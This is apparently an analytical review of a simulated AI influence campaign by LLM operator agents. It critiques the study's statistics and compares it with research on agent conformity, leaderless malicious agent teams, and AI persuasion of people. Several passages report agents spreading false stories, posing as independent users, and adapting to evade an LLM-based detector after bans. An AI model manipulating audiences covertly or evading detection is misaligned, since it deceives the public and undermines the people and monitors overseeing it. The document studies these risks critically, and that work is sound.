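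The additional re-shares do not seem to have come from a wider audience. The researchers scored the diversity of each operator's audience by how evenly reactions were spread among ordinary agents, where 1 means that every agent reacted equally often. The averages were 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613, which did not differ significantly. If the calculation includes agents that never reacted, a score of 0.62 could mean that 25 of the 40 reacted equally often and the other 15 not at all. The score does not distinguish supporters from opponents, so it cannot show whether the campaign was reaching opponents.

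Counting the original post, the average cascade had 3.74 posts in Common Goal, 4.22 in Teammate Awareness and 4.37 in Collective Decision-Making. Ordinary agents' direct re-shares and comments made up around 40% of the posts that followed the original. The rest came from the operators or from further down the chains.

The response to the operators' posts was uneven, and many posts got no reaction from anyone, teammates included. The average cascade depth was 0.51 in Common Goal, 0.58 in Teammate Awareness and 0.53 in Collective Decision-Making. Depth is the length of the longest chain of reactions, so a post that nobody re-shares or answers has a depth of 0 and any other post has a depth of at least 1. The share of posts with a reaction therefore cannot exceed the average depth, which means that at least 49% of posts got no reaction in Common Goal, at least 42% in Teammate Awareness and at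 least 47% in Collective Decision-Making.

Some of the posts that got no response were probably made in the last few steps, so they had little time to get one. Still, the campaign's reach came from a minority of its posts, or at most a little over half. Those that got any response averaged at least five reactions each. The paper illustrates the cascades with the largest one from each condition and calls them "representative", which they can hardly be when so many posts got no response.

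### Which differences hold up

Orlando and colleagues tested many of their results with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the values from two conditions together to see whether one condition's values tend to be higher. The test assumes that the values are independent, but here they are not. For text similarity, each value compares a pair of posts. If ten operators write 200 posts in a run, these form 19,900 pairs, and every post belongs to 199 of them. If the model settled on a stock phrase in one run, thousands of values would shift. Co-retweet similarity values aren't independent either, because each operator belongs to nine pairs, and neither are the values for comments, because many comments answer one another.

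Treating such values as separate pieces of evidence makes tiny differences look certain. The preprint reported average text similarity of 0.89 in Common Goal and 0.90 in Teammate Awareness, with p < 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries if there were no real difference. In the published version, after the researchers did more runs, the averages are 0.86 and 0.87. The gap is still 0.01, but both averages fell by 0.03, three times the size of the gap.

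The researchers reported no significance tests for the network measures because they considered ten values per condition too few. This was a mistake, since the standard two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.00001 with ten runs per condition if every value in one condition exceeds every value in the other. Leaving out the tests was sensible for the preprint, which had only three runs per condition, because the test could not then give a p-value below 0.10.

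A better approach is to treat each run as one observation. The published averages and standard deviations are enough for a rough version of this test. It divides the difference between two conditions by its standard error, which is how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the whole experiment. With ten runs per condition, a ratio much above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

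| Measure | Effect of names and orders | Ratio to standard error | Further effect of planning | Ratio to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares going to teammates | +0.13 | 5.0 | −0.01 | −0.9 |
| Density | +0.15 | 6.1 | −0.03 | −1.3 |
| Comment sentiment | +0.11 | 7.0 | +0.02 | 1.5 |
| Text similarity | +0.01 | 0.3 | +0.04 | 1.3 |
| Co-retweet similarity | +0.03 | 1.9 | +0.05 | 3.5 |
| Cascade size | +0.48 | 3.3 | +0.15 | 1.0 |
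| Hashtag in original posts (three runs) | +0.05 | 0.4 | +0.07 | 2.0 |

By this check, the names and orders clearly made the operators concentrate on one another and comment more warmly. They probably also made the cascades larger. Planning clearly increased the overlap in what the operators re-shared. The differences in text similarity could be noise.

The hashtag result, the one closest to a campaign's goal, is also uncertain. Its rates probably still come from three runs, and a ratio of 2 is not enough with so few. In Common Goal, the average was 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.19. Three runs at 0.23, 0.42 and 0.61 would produce those numbers, and the highest would exceed the Collective Decision-Making average of 0.54. Orlando and colleagues did not test these rates for significance either, again because of the small sample, but they conclude that the results support their hypothesis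 about hashtag adoption.

The ratios depend on reading the printed spreads as variation between runs, which is how the researchers discuss them in the text. But the caption of the coordination table includes the phrase "standard deviation of the mean", which can also mean the standard error. If it does here, the ratios for those measures would be about three times smaller, and hardly any would be convincing.

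The two conditions may also look equivalent on the network measures because both are near the maximum. Without planning, 96% of re-shares already went to teammates and 81 of the 90 possible ties existed, so planning could add almost nothing. In the 500-agent simulation, densities were far below the maximum, and the names and orders still produced 80% of the total gain in density and about 90% of the gain in clustering. This is weak evidence because each condition was run only once, but it suggests that the near-equivalence was not just a result of the group's small size.

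### What "persuaded" and "false information" can mean here

Orlando and colleagues class hashtag adoption and engagement as "influence outcomes", but the experiment gives no evidence that the operators persuaded agents in either half of the audience. The sympathetic agents already agreed with the campaign's politics, so they could spread its hashtag without changing their minds. The opponents could have used it to attack the candidate.

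The researchers could have learned more by having a person or a language model sort the opponents' existing hashtag posts by their attitude to the candidate. They used their sentiment program only on comments, and it would not be enough for this task, since an angry post may well support the campaign.

Another option is to measure belief directly. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which the researchers record how strongly each agent believes a single proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every round. A rise in that number would at least mean that the agent's stated belief had changed. The USC study has no such measure, and its ordinary agents kept the same written profile throughout.

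What people post doesn't always reflect what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for the theory, participants came to believe it more, but this had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote. Anyone counting posts would have missed the change in belief. A reader of the USC study may make the opposite mistake and infer a change in belief from posts alone.

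"False information" has even less support in the results, since the researchers did not measure whether posts were true. Some claims cannot be checked, such as praise for the candidate's record on jobs, because the candidate is fictitious. Operators may have made false claims about real matters, such as crime or the economy, and the researchers could look for those in the logs.

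## Other simulations of AI agents influencing one another

Other simulations that used different models and much larger populations support the USC finding that AI agents can work as a team without a leader. They are less clear on whether planning helps, and they give almost no evidence that a team of agents can persuade opponents. None repeats the USC experiment.

Every agent in the USC runs used the same model, so a repeat with other models would be useful, and Orlando and colleagues asked for one in their preprint. Their own 500-agent version tested a larger group. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the later simulation closest in subject. It cites the USC paper but has no counterpart to that study's three conditions. The USC code is public and a run takes about two days, so another group could run each condition once in about a week if its model ran at a similar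 speed.

### Agreement without a plan

AI agents can come to agree with one another even when they have no goal or team. In experiments that Giordano De Marzo of the University of Konstanz and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026, each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then took one agent at a time, showed it what all the others had picked and asked it to pick again. Öz (2026) explains in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the prompts contained no instruction to follow the majority, and that the agents had no reward for agreeing and no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families, and most tended to pick the more popular option.

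Suppose 27 of 50 agents hold option A. The next agent to choose will probably pick A too, and if it held B before, A's lead grows and later agents become even more likely to pick A. The researchers call the strength of this tendency to follow the majority the majority force. It differs between models, but the rest of the mathematical law is the same for all ten. The same law also describes how atoms line up in a magnet. The researchers used it to estimate how large a group could get before agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so the limits for current models may well be higher.

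Conformity probably explains only a small part of what happened in the USC Common Goal condition, where operators gave more than four-fifths of their re-shares to teammates, even though no prompt had named them. The ordinary agents ran on the same model, so they should have had the same tendency to follow the crowd, yet they re-shared operators' posts only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Most of the difference between the two groups must come from their prompts.

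The spread of the hashtag is also hard to explain by conformity. Only ten of the 50 accounts had it at the start, so an agent that copied the majority would have left it out. Conformity could have helped it spread later, once around half of all original posts contained it.

The 500-agent runs also suggest that the shared assignment, rather than conformity, kept the operators' messages alike. Llama 3 70B, with its limit of about 30, is an older relative of the model in the USC study. If conformity had kept the messages alike, a team of 100 should have drifted apart more than a team of ten. But in Common Goal, the operators' posts were about as similar in the large team as in the small one. This is weak evidence, since picking between two options while seeing everyone's choice is very different from writing posts in response to a feed.

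A cleaner test would give the operators two interchangeable hashtags, with no names and no orders to coordinate, and check whether the team settled on one. De Marzo told Öz that the existing experiments show "a basic ingredient is in place", but that this does not mean agents can already work together on complex tasks.

The agents in these experiments changed their stated choices, but they had no reason to prefer either option. It would be more worrying if they gave up an answer they had good reason to hold. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) mentions two follow-up preprints which suggest that the same tendency to conform can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values.

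### Teams with a leader and teams without one

The best evidence that a team of agents does not need a leader comes from *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones on a simulated social network. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Unlike the USC study, this one was about misinformation, and the malicious agents had to spread false news stories taken from a collection of real articles and posts.

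In one version, a leader agent reviewed the group's progress and assigned tasks to the others. In the other, which had no leader, the agents could recognize their teammates' posts and decided for themselves which to support. Over ten runs, the leaderless groups collected more likes, re-shares and comments from ordinary agents. They also sold more and made more profit in a different task, in which dishonest buyers and sellers manipulated an online shop with fake reviews and purchases. The social-network result also held with Llama 3.1 8B. Ren and colleagues present these comparisons as charts, without figures for the size of the gap.

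Llama 3.1 8B worked in Ren and colleagues' simulation, although the USC researchers had rejected it because it struggled to write campaign posts that fitted the context. Ren and colleagues' agents started with ready-made false stories and chose from a list of actions, which is probably easier for a small model.

The leaderless agents still received substantial instructions, however. Each malicious agent's prompt described it as "a member of a malicious group on Twitter" and explained the group's aim. The prompt also included the number of partners, an update on how the group's posts were doing, and the lessons other members had drawn from their own attempts. When the researchers removed these shared lessons, the group did less damage. The leaderless version is therefore closer to the USC study's Teammate Awareness condition, with progress reports added, than to its Common Goal condition.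 The researchers did not test agents that shared a goal without knowing about the group, so their results cannot show whether teamwork appears unprompted.

The two studies found different effects of planning. Ren and colleagues found that central direction made their groups less effective, and suggest that agents under a leader behaved too much alike and explored less. In the USC study, planning also made the operators more alike, at least in what they re-shared, but ordinary agents re-shared the operators' posts slightly more often than without planning.

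One reason may be that the USC agents voted on general strategies, whereas in Ren and colleagues' simulation a leader assigned tasks. The feeds also differed. Ren and colleagues' platform recommended posts partly by matching them to each user's interests, which should help a group whose posts vary. Half of the USC feed was random, so varied posts helped the operators much less.

Ren and colleagues also tried countermeasures, which the USC platform did not have. Halfway through some runs, they put a warning on every post by a malicious agent. The false stories then spread more slowly, and the malicious agents switched to writing new, more carefully worded posts. In other runs, a detector based on GPT-4 checked accounts every ten steps and removed those it judged malicious. Its average accuracy fell from 94.7% in the second round to 91.3% in the tenth as the remaining malicious agents began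 to imitate ordinary users.

Ren and colleagues write that such patterns emerge "without explicit programming". But after each round of bans, the surviving agents received a list of the banned accounts and what they had done, along with the instruction "You must avoid similar behavior to prevent detection". As in the USC study, the researchers wrote the aim into the prompt, and the agents worked out the details.

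IO Factory has the most built-in organization. Olejnik and colleagues put 1,000 operators among 10,000 ordinary agents, all running on Gemma 4 31B, and ran a ten-phase campaign. The operators first study the population and draft their narratives, and are not allowed to post about the campaign until the fourth phase. Later they relay one another's material, join ordinary users' conversations and amplify what is already circulating. The software limits what they can do in each phase. A manager agent, which never posts, reviews the results and sends the operators private guidance.

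Olejnik's own account of the project in TechLetters, *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, uses "autonomous" in much the same sense as the USC researchers do. People set the target, the direction of change and the limits in advance, and the agents chose each action.

The table compares what the agents in each simulation had to go on.

| Simulation | Shared goal | Knew their teammates | Saw the team's results | Plan or leader |
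|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority experiments (Öz) | No | No team | Saw everyone's choices | None |
| Orlando and colleagues, Common Goal | Yes | No | No | None |
| Same, Teammate Awareness | Yes | Yes, with orders to coordinate | No | None |
| Same, Collective Decision-Making | Yes | Yes, with orders to coordinate | Every five steps | Plan chosen by vote |
| Ren and colleagues, leaderless | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
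| Same, with a leader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leader sets tasks |
| Olejnik and colleagues | Yes | Not stated | Through the manager | Manager and ten fixed phases |

Common Goal is the only row in which agents had a shared goal but no list of teammates, no reports and no plan. So the USC study is still the only evidence that teamwork emerges by itself among agents with a shared goal, but its Common Goal prompt mentioned an "orchestrated" campaign.

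For every run with operators, IO Factory included a matching run with the same ordinary agents but no operators or manager. This comparison shows how much the campaign changed, but not how much coordination contributed, because there was no run with 1,000 operators working separately. The USC study compared three levels of coordination but had no run without a campaign. An experiment that compared no operators, uncoordinated operators and coordinated operators would measure both effects.

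### The size of the group and its access to an audience

Ren and colleagues varied the number of malicious agents from one to 100 in the leaderless version. They kept the group's total activity the same, so a lone agent acted far more often than each member of a large group. Likes, re-shares and comments from ordinary agents all rose with the number of malicious agents, though each additional malicious agent contributed less.

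A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, but more than ten clearly increased it. Ren and colleagues think a lone agent keeps promoting the few posts it prefers, while a group promotes more posts. They did not test this explanation.

This fits the USC result in that many modestly active accounts can achieve more than one busy account. But the USC study never varied the team's size while keeping the audience fixed. In its larger version, operators still made up a fifth of the accounts.

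IO Factory used larger simulations. According to TechLetters, runs with up to 100,000 ordinary agents gave results consistent with the smaller ones. The paper describes its largest run, with 10,000 operators, as a test of whether the software could handle that scale, and bases its evidence about the campaign's effect on the 10,000-user runs. Olejnik and colleagues say that trial runs with Qwen and GLM models showed that the system works with them, but not that the agents would behave the same way.

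A large team is of little use if nobody sees its posts. Filippo Menczer's group at Indiana University studied this problem in a simulation without language models, in which every account follows simple rules. In the first version, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an account either posts something new or re-shares a post from its feed, and it is more likely to pick an appealing one. The appeal of a post that originates with a person matches its quality, while posts from fake accounts have no quality but can be just as appealing or more so. The fake accounts do not plan or learn. The researchers measured the average quality of the posts in circulation, which is not a direct measure of anyone's opinions.

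One simulation study compared three tactics, which were getting more people to follow the fake accounts (infiltration), making the posts more appealing, and seeking popular followers. Infiltration did the most damage. In networks of about 10,000 accounts, the quality of content dropped abruptly once people followed around 1% of the fake accounts, and above that level the appeal of the posts hardly mattered.

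Targeting popular users added little harm when infiltration was low. When infiltration was high, targeting them did less harm than picking followers at random, because the worthless posts were concentrated in popular users' feeds and many other users received none.

Truong, Lou and colleagues later ran the model, now called SimSoM, on data from a real network (*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, 2024). Menczer has since written in *Stuff* that infiltration was "by far the most effective" tactic in a simulation of fake-account swarms.

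In Lou and colleagues' model, a fake account without followers is harmless, and infiltrating the network by gaining followers is the tactic that matters most. The operators in the USC simulation had little need to do this, because the random half of the feed delivered their posts to everyone. Coordination helped them promote their posts but not gain followers, so it might have achieved much less on a platform that showed users only the accounts they followed.

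### Posts, scores and stated attitudes

Like the USC researchers, Ren and colleagues measured how ordinary agents reacted to the campaign's posts. They counted only ordinary agents' reactions to posts by malicious accounts, an advantage over the USC hashtag rates, which included the operators' own posts. But the ordinary agents' instructions allowed them to like a post because they agreed with it or because they found it interesting, so a like need not mean belief. When commenting, agents also had to indicate whether they agreed with the post, but without an earlier opinion for comparison, their answers can't show whether the campaign changed their views.

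Olejnik and colleagues did track something they describe as audience opinion. Each ordinary agent has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude such as trust in public institutions. When the agent encounters a relevant post, a language model acting as a judge rates the post, and a formula then changes the agent's score by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × the agent's own weight × repetition × rate for the topic × direction × the judge's confidence

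The score is calculated without ever asking the agent what it thinks. As an invented example, suppose the judge rates a post's persuasiveness at 0.5 with a confidence of 0.8, the agent's trust in the source is 0.6, the rate for the topic is 0.1 and the remaining weights are 1. The score then moves by 0.024 in the direction of the post.

The researchers ran two campaigns, each with 13 matched pairs of runs. One tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. Compared with the runs without a campaign, the scores moved in the intended direction by 0.130 for Russia, 0.132 for insects and 0.336 for institutions, or about 1% of the ten-point scale for the first two and 3% for the third. All three shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001). With only 13 pairs, this means the campaign must have moved the scores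 as intended in all or nearly all of them.

That consistency is unsurprising given how the simulation works. The campaign adds posts that argue in one direction, and the formula moves a reader's score in the direction of any relevant post that the judge finds at all persuasive. The average therefore moves as intended unless ordinary agents push back hard enough. The simulation is useful for showing how far the average moves under given assumptions and which posts were responsible. Olejnik and colleagues say explicitly that their figures do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

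In their simulation, the scores for Russia and for insects rose by almost the same amount, yet by the end about 2.9% of ordinary agents' posts were about trust in Russia and only 1.0% were about eating insects. The USC researchers had only evidence of how much agents posted, and by that measure the Russia effort here would have looked nearly three times as successful as the insect one.

In the institutions campaign, 43% of ordinary agents' posts ended up being about the campaign's topic. The researchers did not count such posts in the runs without a campaign, so it is unclear how many the campaign caused. By contrast, no ordinary agents were using the USC study's hashtag at the start.

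In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's stated attitudes changed by asking about them before and after a conversation with another agent. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B. One played a person with a profile from a large US survey, and the researchers created 3,309 such characters. They instructed the other agent, the influencer, to make the first agent's view more extreme over 30 turns. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

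Every five turns, the target agent answered questions about how important the belief was and how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents. It also answered how much money and time it would give to the cause, and whether it would go to war over the belief or join a protest that might turn violent. The questions were kept out of the conversation's record so that they would not affect later turns.

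The influencer had more effect when it reinforced a belief the target already considered important than when it promoted one the target considered unimportant. This was true of all six measures, and also when the researchers used another model, Qwen3-8B. They also compared eight ways of reinforcing a belief, including flattery, criticism of opponents, and claims made with or without evidence. None was consistently the best, so being allowed to make things up gave the influencer no general advantage.

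As in the USC study, agents were easier to influence in a direction their profiles already favoured. The USC hashtag spread more readily among sympathetic agents than among opponents.

The size of the effect may be overstated, however, because the influencer's instructions included its own answers to several of the questions. It rated supporters at 100 and opponents at 0, and would give 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month. In the control conversations, both ratings were 50 and both commitments were zero. A target could pick up the influencer's figures from the conversation without becoming more extreme, and the control figures could lower its answers. This cannot explain the whole effect, because willingness to protest or go to war also rose, and the instructions had no figures for those.

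To check whether the shifts were mere drift or flattery, Seckin and colleagues also asked about a related belief that the influencer had not been told to discuss. Answers about that belief shifted too, while answers about an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable. But the related beliefs were often near-restatements of the original ones. One target believed that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. A model that had picked up a high number for the first could easily repeat it for the second.

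The comparison between the two kinds of belief has a similar weakness. The important beliefs came from the target's own conversation, while the unimportant ones came from a list of ten trivial preferences, such as violets over roses or tea over coffee. A simulated person would naturally be less willing to go to war over violets than over something it cares about. A fairer test would use political or moral beliefs of similar weight that differed only in how much the target cared about them.

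The researchers also report that reinforcement was already ahead at the beginning of the conversations, which they attribute to the target's stronger initial feelings about the important belief. But their measure subtracts the control result for each belief, which should cancel out this initial difference. If the important belief scores 4 in both its conversations and the unimportant one scores 2 in both, the measure is (4 − 4) − (2 − 2) = 0. Either the first measurement came after the influencer had begun, or the groups differed before it started. The gap widened during the conversations, which is better evidence for the effect.

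Even if its results are taken at face value, this study did not test a team of agents. The influencer either strengthened an existing conviction or tried to make the target care about something trivial, and neither required the target to give up a belief. The 20 ordinary agents who opposed the USC campaign were a harder audience because they would have had to change sides.

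## Whether people would respond as the simulated users did

People would probably have picked up the campaign's hashtag less readily than the simulated users did. In direct comparisons, language models have followed other people's choices more easily than people do. In experiments on people, a single AI arguing openly with one person can change political opinions by a large amount, but eight weeks of covert argument barely changed them. The USC operators mostly made a message look popular rather than arguing for it, and there is much less evidence on how people react to that.

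### Models follow others more readily

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, studied the adoption threshold, which is the share of others who must make a choice before a person or a language model makes it too. Someone who joins a messaging app once three of their ten friends use it has a threshold of 30%. *npj Complexity* published the study on 6 November 2026. An article in the Russian online newspaper Век, *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), describes that version, which covers five models.

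The researchers took data from two earlier experiments on people and gave the models similar tasks. In one, 277 participants judged energy policies, knowing what share of other people supported each. In the other, 284 participants decided whether to switch to a messaging app, knowing how many of their contacts already used it. The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the participants did before they chose the same thing.

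A small difference in thresholds can greatly change how far something spreads. Suppose one of ten users will use a hashtag unprompted, another will use it once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on up to nine. The first user prompts the second, the two of them prompt the third, and eventually all ten use it. But if only the second user changes, and waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first user.

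Hitz and colleagues used their thresholds in 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the people with AI agents. The behaviour spread further as the share of agents grew, and even a small share made a difference. All 40 members of the USC audience were agents, which puts that audience at the far end of the range.

As Век points out, the study's models only answered structured questions, and the researchers calculated the spread. Nobody released bots into a real community. Switching to a new app takes some effort, whereas adding a hashtag takes almost no effort, so people's thresholds for hashtags could be low as well.

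*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) discusses a simulation of Reddit that is a closer parallel to the USC platform. Its creators gave comments an initial like or dislike and checked whether later users did the same. The agents showed this herd effect more strongly than people do. The USC operators kept producing the same kind of signal by reacting visibly to one another's posts.

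Models also seem to overreact to cues unrelated to other users. Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading models a decision-making task adapted from one designed for people. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, the models responded much more strongly than people do to small changes in how the options were presented.

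### How researchers check simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate human behaviour, to see whether the studies had established operational validity. A model has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations it is supposed to cover. A simulated network might be good enough to compare two ways of ordering a feed but useless for predicting how many people will join a campaign. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that even the most rigorous checks in the 35 studies did not adequately show operational validity.

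In 12 of the studies, a main check was whether people, or another language model, found the agents' behaviour believable. This is an easy test for a system trained to produce plausible text. In 14, a main check was whether the simulation reproduced a well-known social pattern, without a numerical comparison. In another 12, a main check was a comparison with data from real people, which is a better method.

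Two of the 35 studies are the direct ancestors of the USC platform. Ferraro and colleagues compared their agents' keywords, interests and posts with those of real users. Orlando, Russo and colleagues looked for the friendship paradox, the finding that people's friends have more friends than they do on average. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because the paradox is mostly arithmetic. Suppose someone goes through every account's list of whom it follows and writes down each listed account's number of followers. An account with *k* followers turns up *k* times, so the average of the numbers written down is

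Σ*k*² / Σ*k* = mean + variance / mean

The average across the lists is higher than the ordinary mean whenever accounts differ in their number of followers. If five accounts have 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0 followers, the mean is 1.2, but the average across the lists is 18/6 = 3. Agents that followed one another at random would show the same paradox, so finding it is very weak evidence that they behave like people.

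The ordinary agents in the USC study were based on real tweets, which makes their starting points more realistic but does not show whether they react to a campaign as real people would. This would be hard to check because the candidate was fictitious and no real users saw the hashtag.

Larooij and Törnberg think that language models may make the old problems of simulation worse. It is hard to trace why a model produced a given output, and models that play members of a social group often exaggerate its stereotypes. They may also reproduce events from their training text, when the point of a simulation is for events to arise from the agents' interactions. This last risk is serious for the USC study. Llama 3.3 almost certainly learned from text about troll farms and hashtag campaigns, and the prompt told the operators that they were state-sponsored operators in an influence campaign. Their plans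 resembled those of real campaigns, perhaps because the model was repeating what others had written about such campaigns.

Whether the operators' tactics come from reasoning or from training data makes no practical difference, because the operators in a real campaign of this kind would also be language models. The doubts about simulated people apply to the other 40 accounts.

### The case for simulating anyway

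The strongest argument for simulated audiences is that experimenting on real ones can provoke ethical objections. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated real users on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. An ethical backlash ended the experiment.

Supporters of the method can also point to patterns that nobody programmed. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues (2024) studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots. Over time, the bots formed communities with others that used the same language, and the 17,746 that mostly used English formed communities around similar content. People also tend to group with others like themselves, which is called homophily. The result about content is more interesting, since bots that write in different languages have an obvious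 reason to form separate communities. James He works for a London company called Artificial Societies, which presumably has an interest in the method's success.

Homophily concerns who connects with whom. A simulation could reproduce this accurately and still badly misestimate how many exposures a user needs before repeating a slogan, which is what matters for the hashtag in the USC study.

Törnberg has both criticized and defended this kind of simulation. A few months after the review came out, he and Larooij released their simulation of an all-chatbot platform, and Tangermann quotes him as saying that such agents capture "human behavior in a more plausible way". The two positions are compatible if simulations are used to suggest what might happen and other kinds of studies then test it. Many such studies of AI persuasion now exist.

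### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. The typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

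The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
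|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

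Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

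A social media post does not offer the same opportunity, because it has room for only one or two claims and its author cannot see what a particular reader objects to. An operator could use the same technique in a long exchange of replies, but the USC operators directed a smaller share of their comments at outsiders as they became better organized.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

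AI can change what people do as well as what they think. Another of the experiments gave participants a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier work, effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated.

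### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation and were being paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that, whenever an economic policy came up naturally, argued against their view of it without announcing that it was doing so. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

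Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The covert argument would move someone with the median view to about the 51st percentile, and the conversation would move them to about the 64th. On a question with only two possible answers, the effects were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the conversation.

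The covert effect may have been zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that large has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would make the estimate more precise, but the estimated effect is still very small for two months of effort.

Secrecy may not explain the whole gap. People don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, so the covert version may have had few chances to argue. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. But the scarcity of chances is part of the result, because a covert chatbot would face it in practice too. Velez and colleagues argue that chatbots cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note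 that the 14 minutes of sustained attention in their own work would be hard to get from anyone who isn't being paid.

Like a chatbot, an influence campaign on social media has trouble getting attention, but it can raise the subject itself and show people a message repeatedly. The campaign in the USC study also relied on a kind of pressure that a single chatbot cannot apply.

### Many accounts that agree

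In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Ten accounts that pose as unconnected citizens are manipulating people even if everything they post is true, whereas an AI that argues openly for a policy is persuading them.

In a conversation, an AI has one person's attention and can answer each objection. A reader scrolling past ten similar posts gets no answers and may not stop to read any of them. They might still change their mind if they think that so many people can't all be wrong, or that it has become normal to hold this opinion in public. This works only if the accounts seem independent, because ten posts are better evidence of public opinion than one only when they come from unconnected people.

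Posing as a person may make each account less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. A covert account gives up this advantage in order to look like another person who holds the view.

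*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested the crowd effect directly by having 127 people each discuss a question in a group chat with three AI agents over four rounds. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two were supportive. In a third version, the two supportive agents changed sides one after the other.

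On questions of fact, unanimous disagreement produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion. The changes were smaller and less consistent on questions of value, such as policy preferences. This is mildly reassuring, because support for a political candidate is mostly a question of value.

The evidence for the crowd effect has two weaknesses. Three opposing agents supply more counterarguments than one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims matters a great deal, so the extra arguments may have moved people rather than the agents' agreement. The clearest results also measure only how far people moved, whether towards the agents or away from them. When direction counted, the gap between unanimous disagreement and the version in which agents changed sides was about 4 points on a 100-point scale and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

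What participants wrote afterwards may be more useful for judging the USC campaign. When the agents seemed repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and became more attached to their original view. Real people might also have minded how alike the USC operators' posts were, though the simulated users showed no sign of it.

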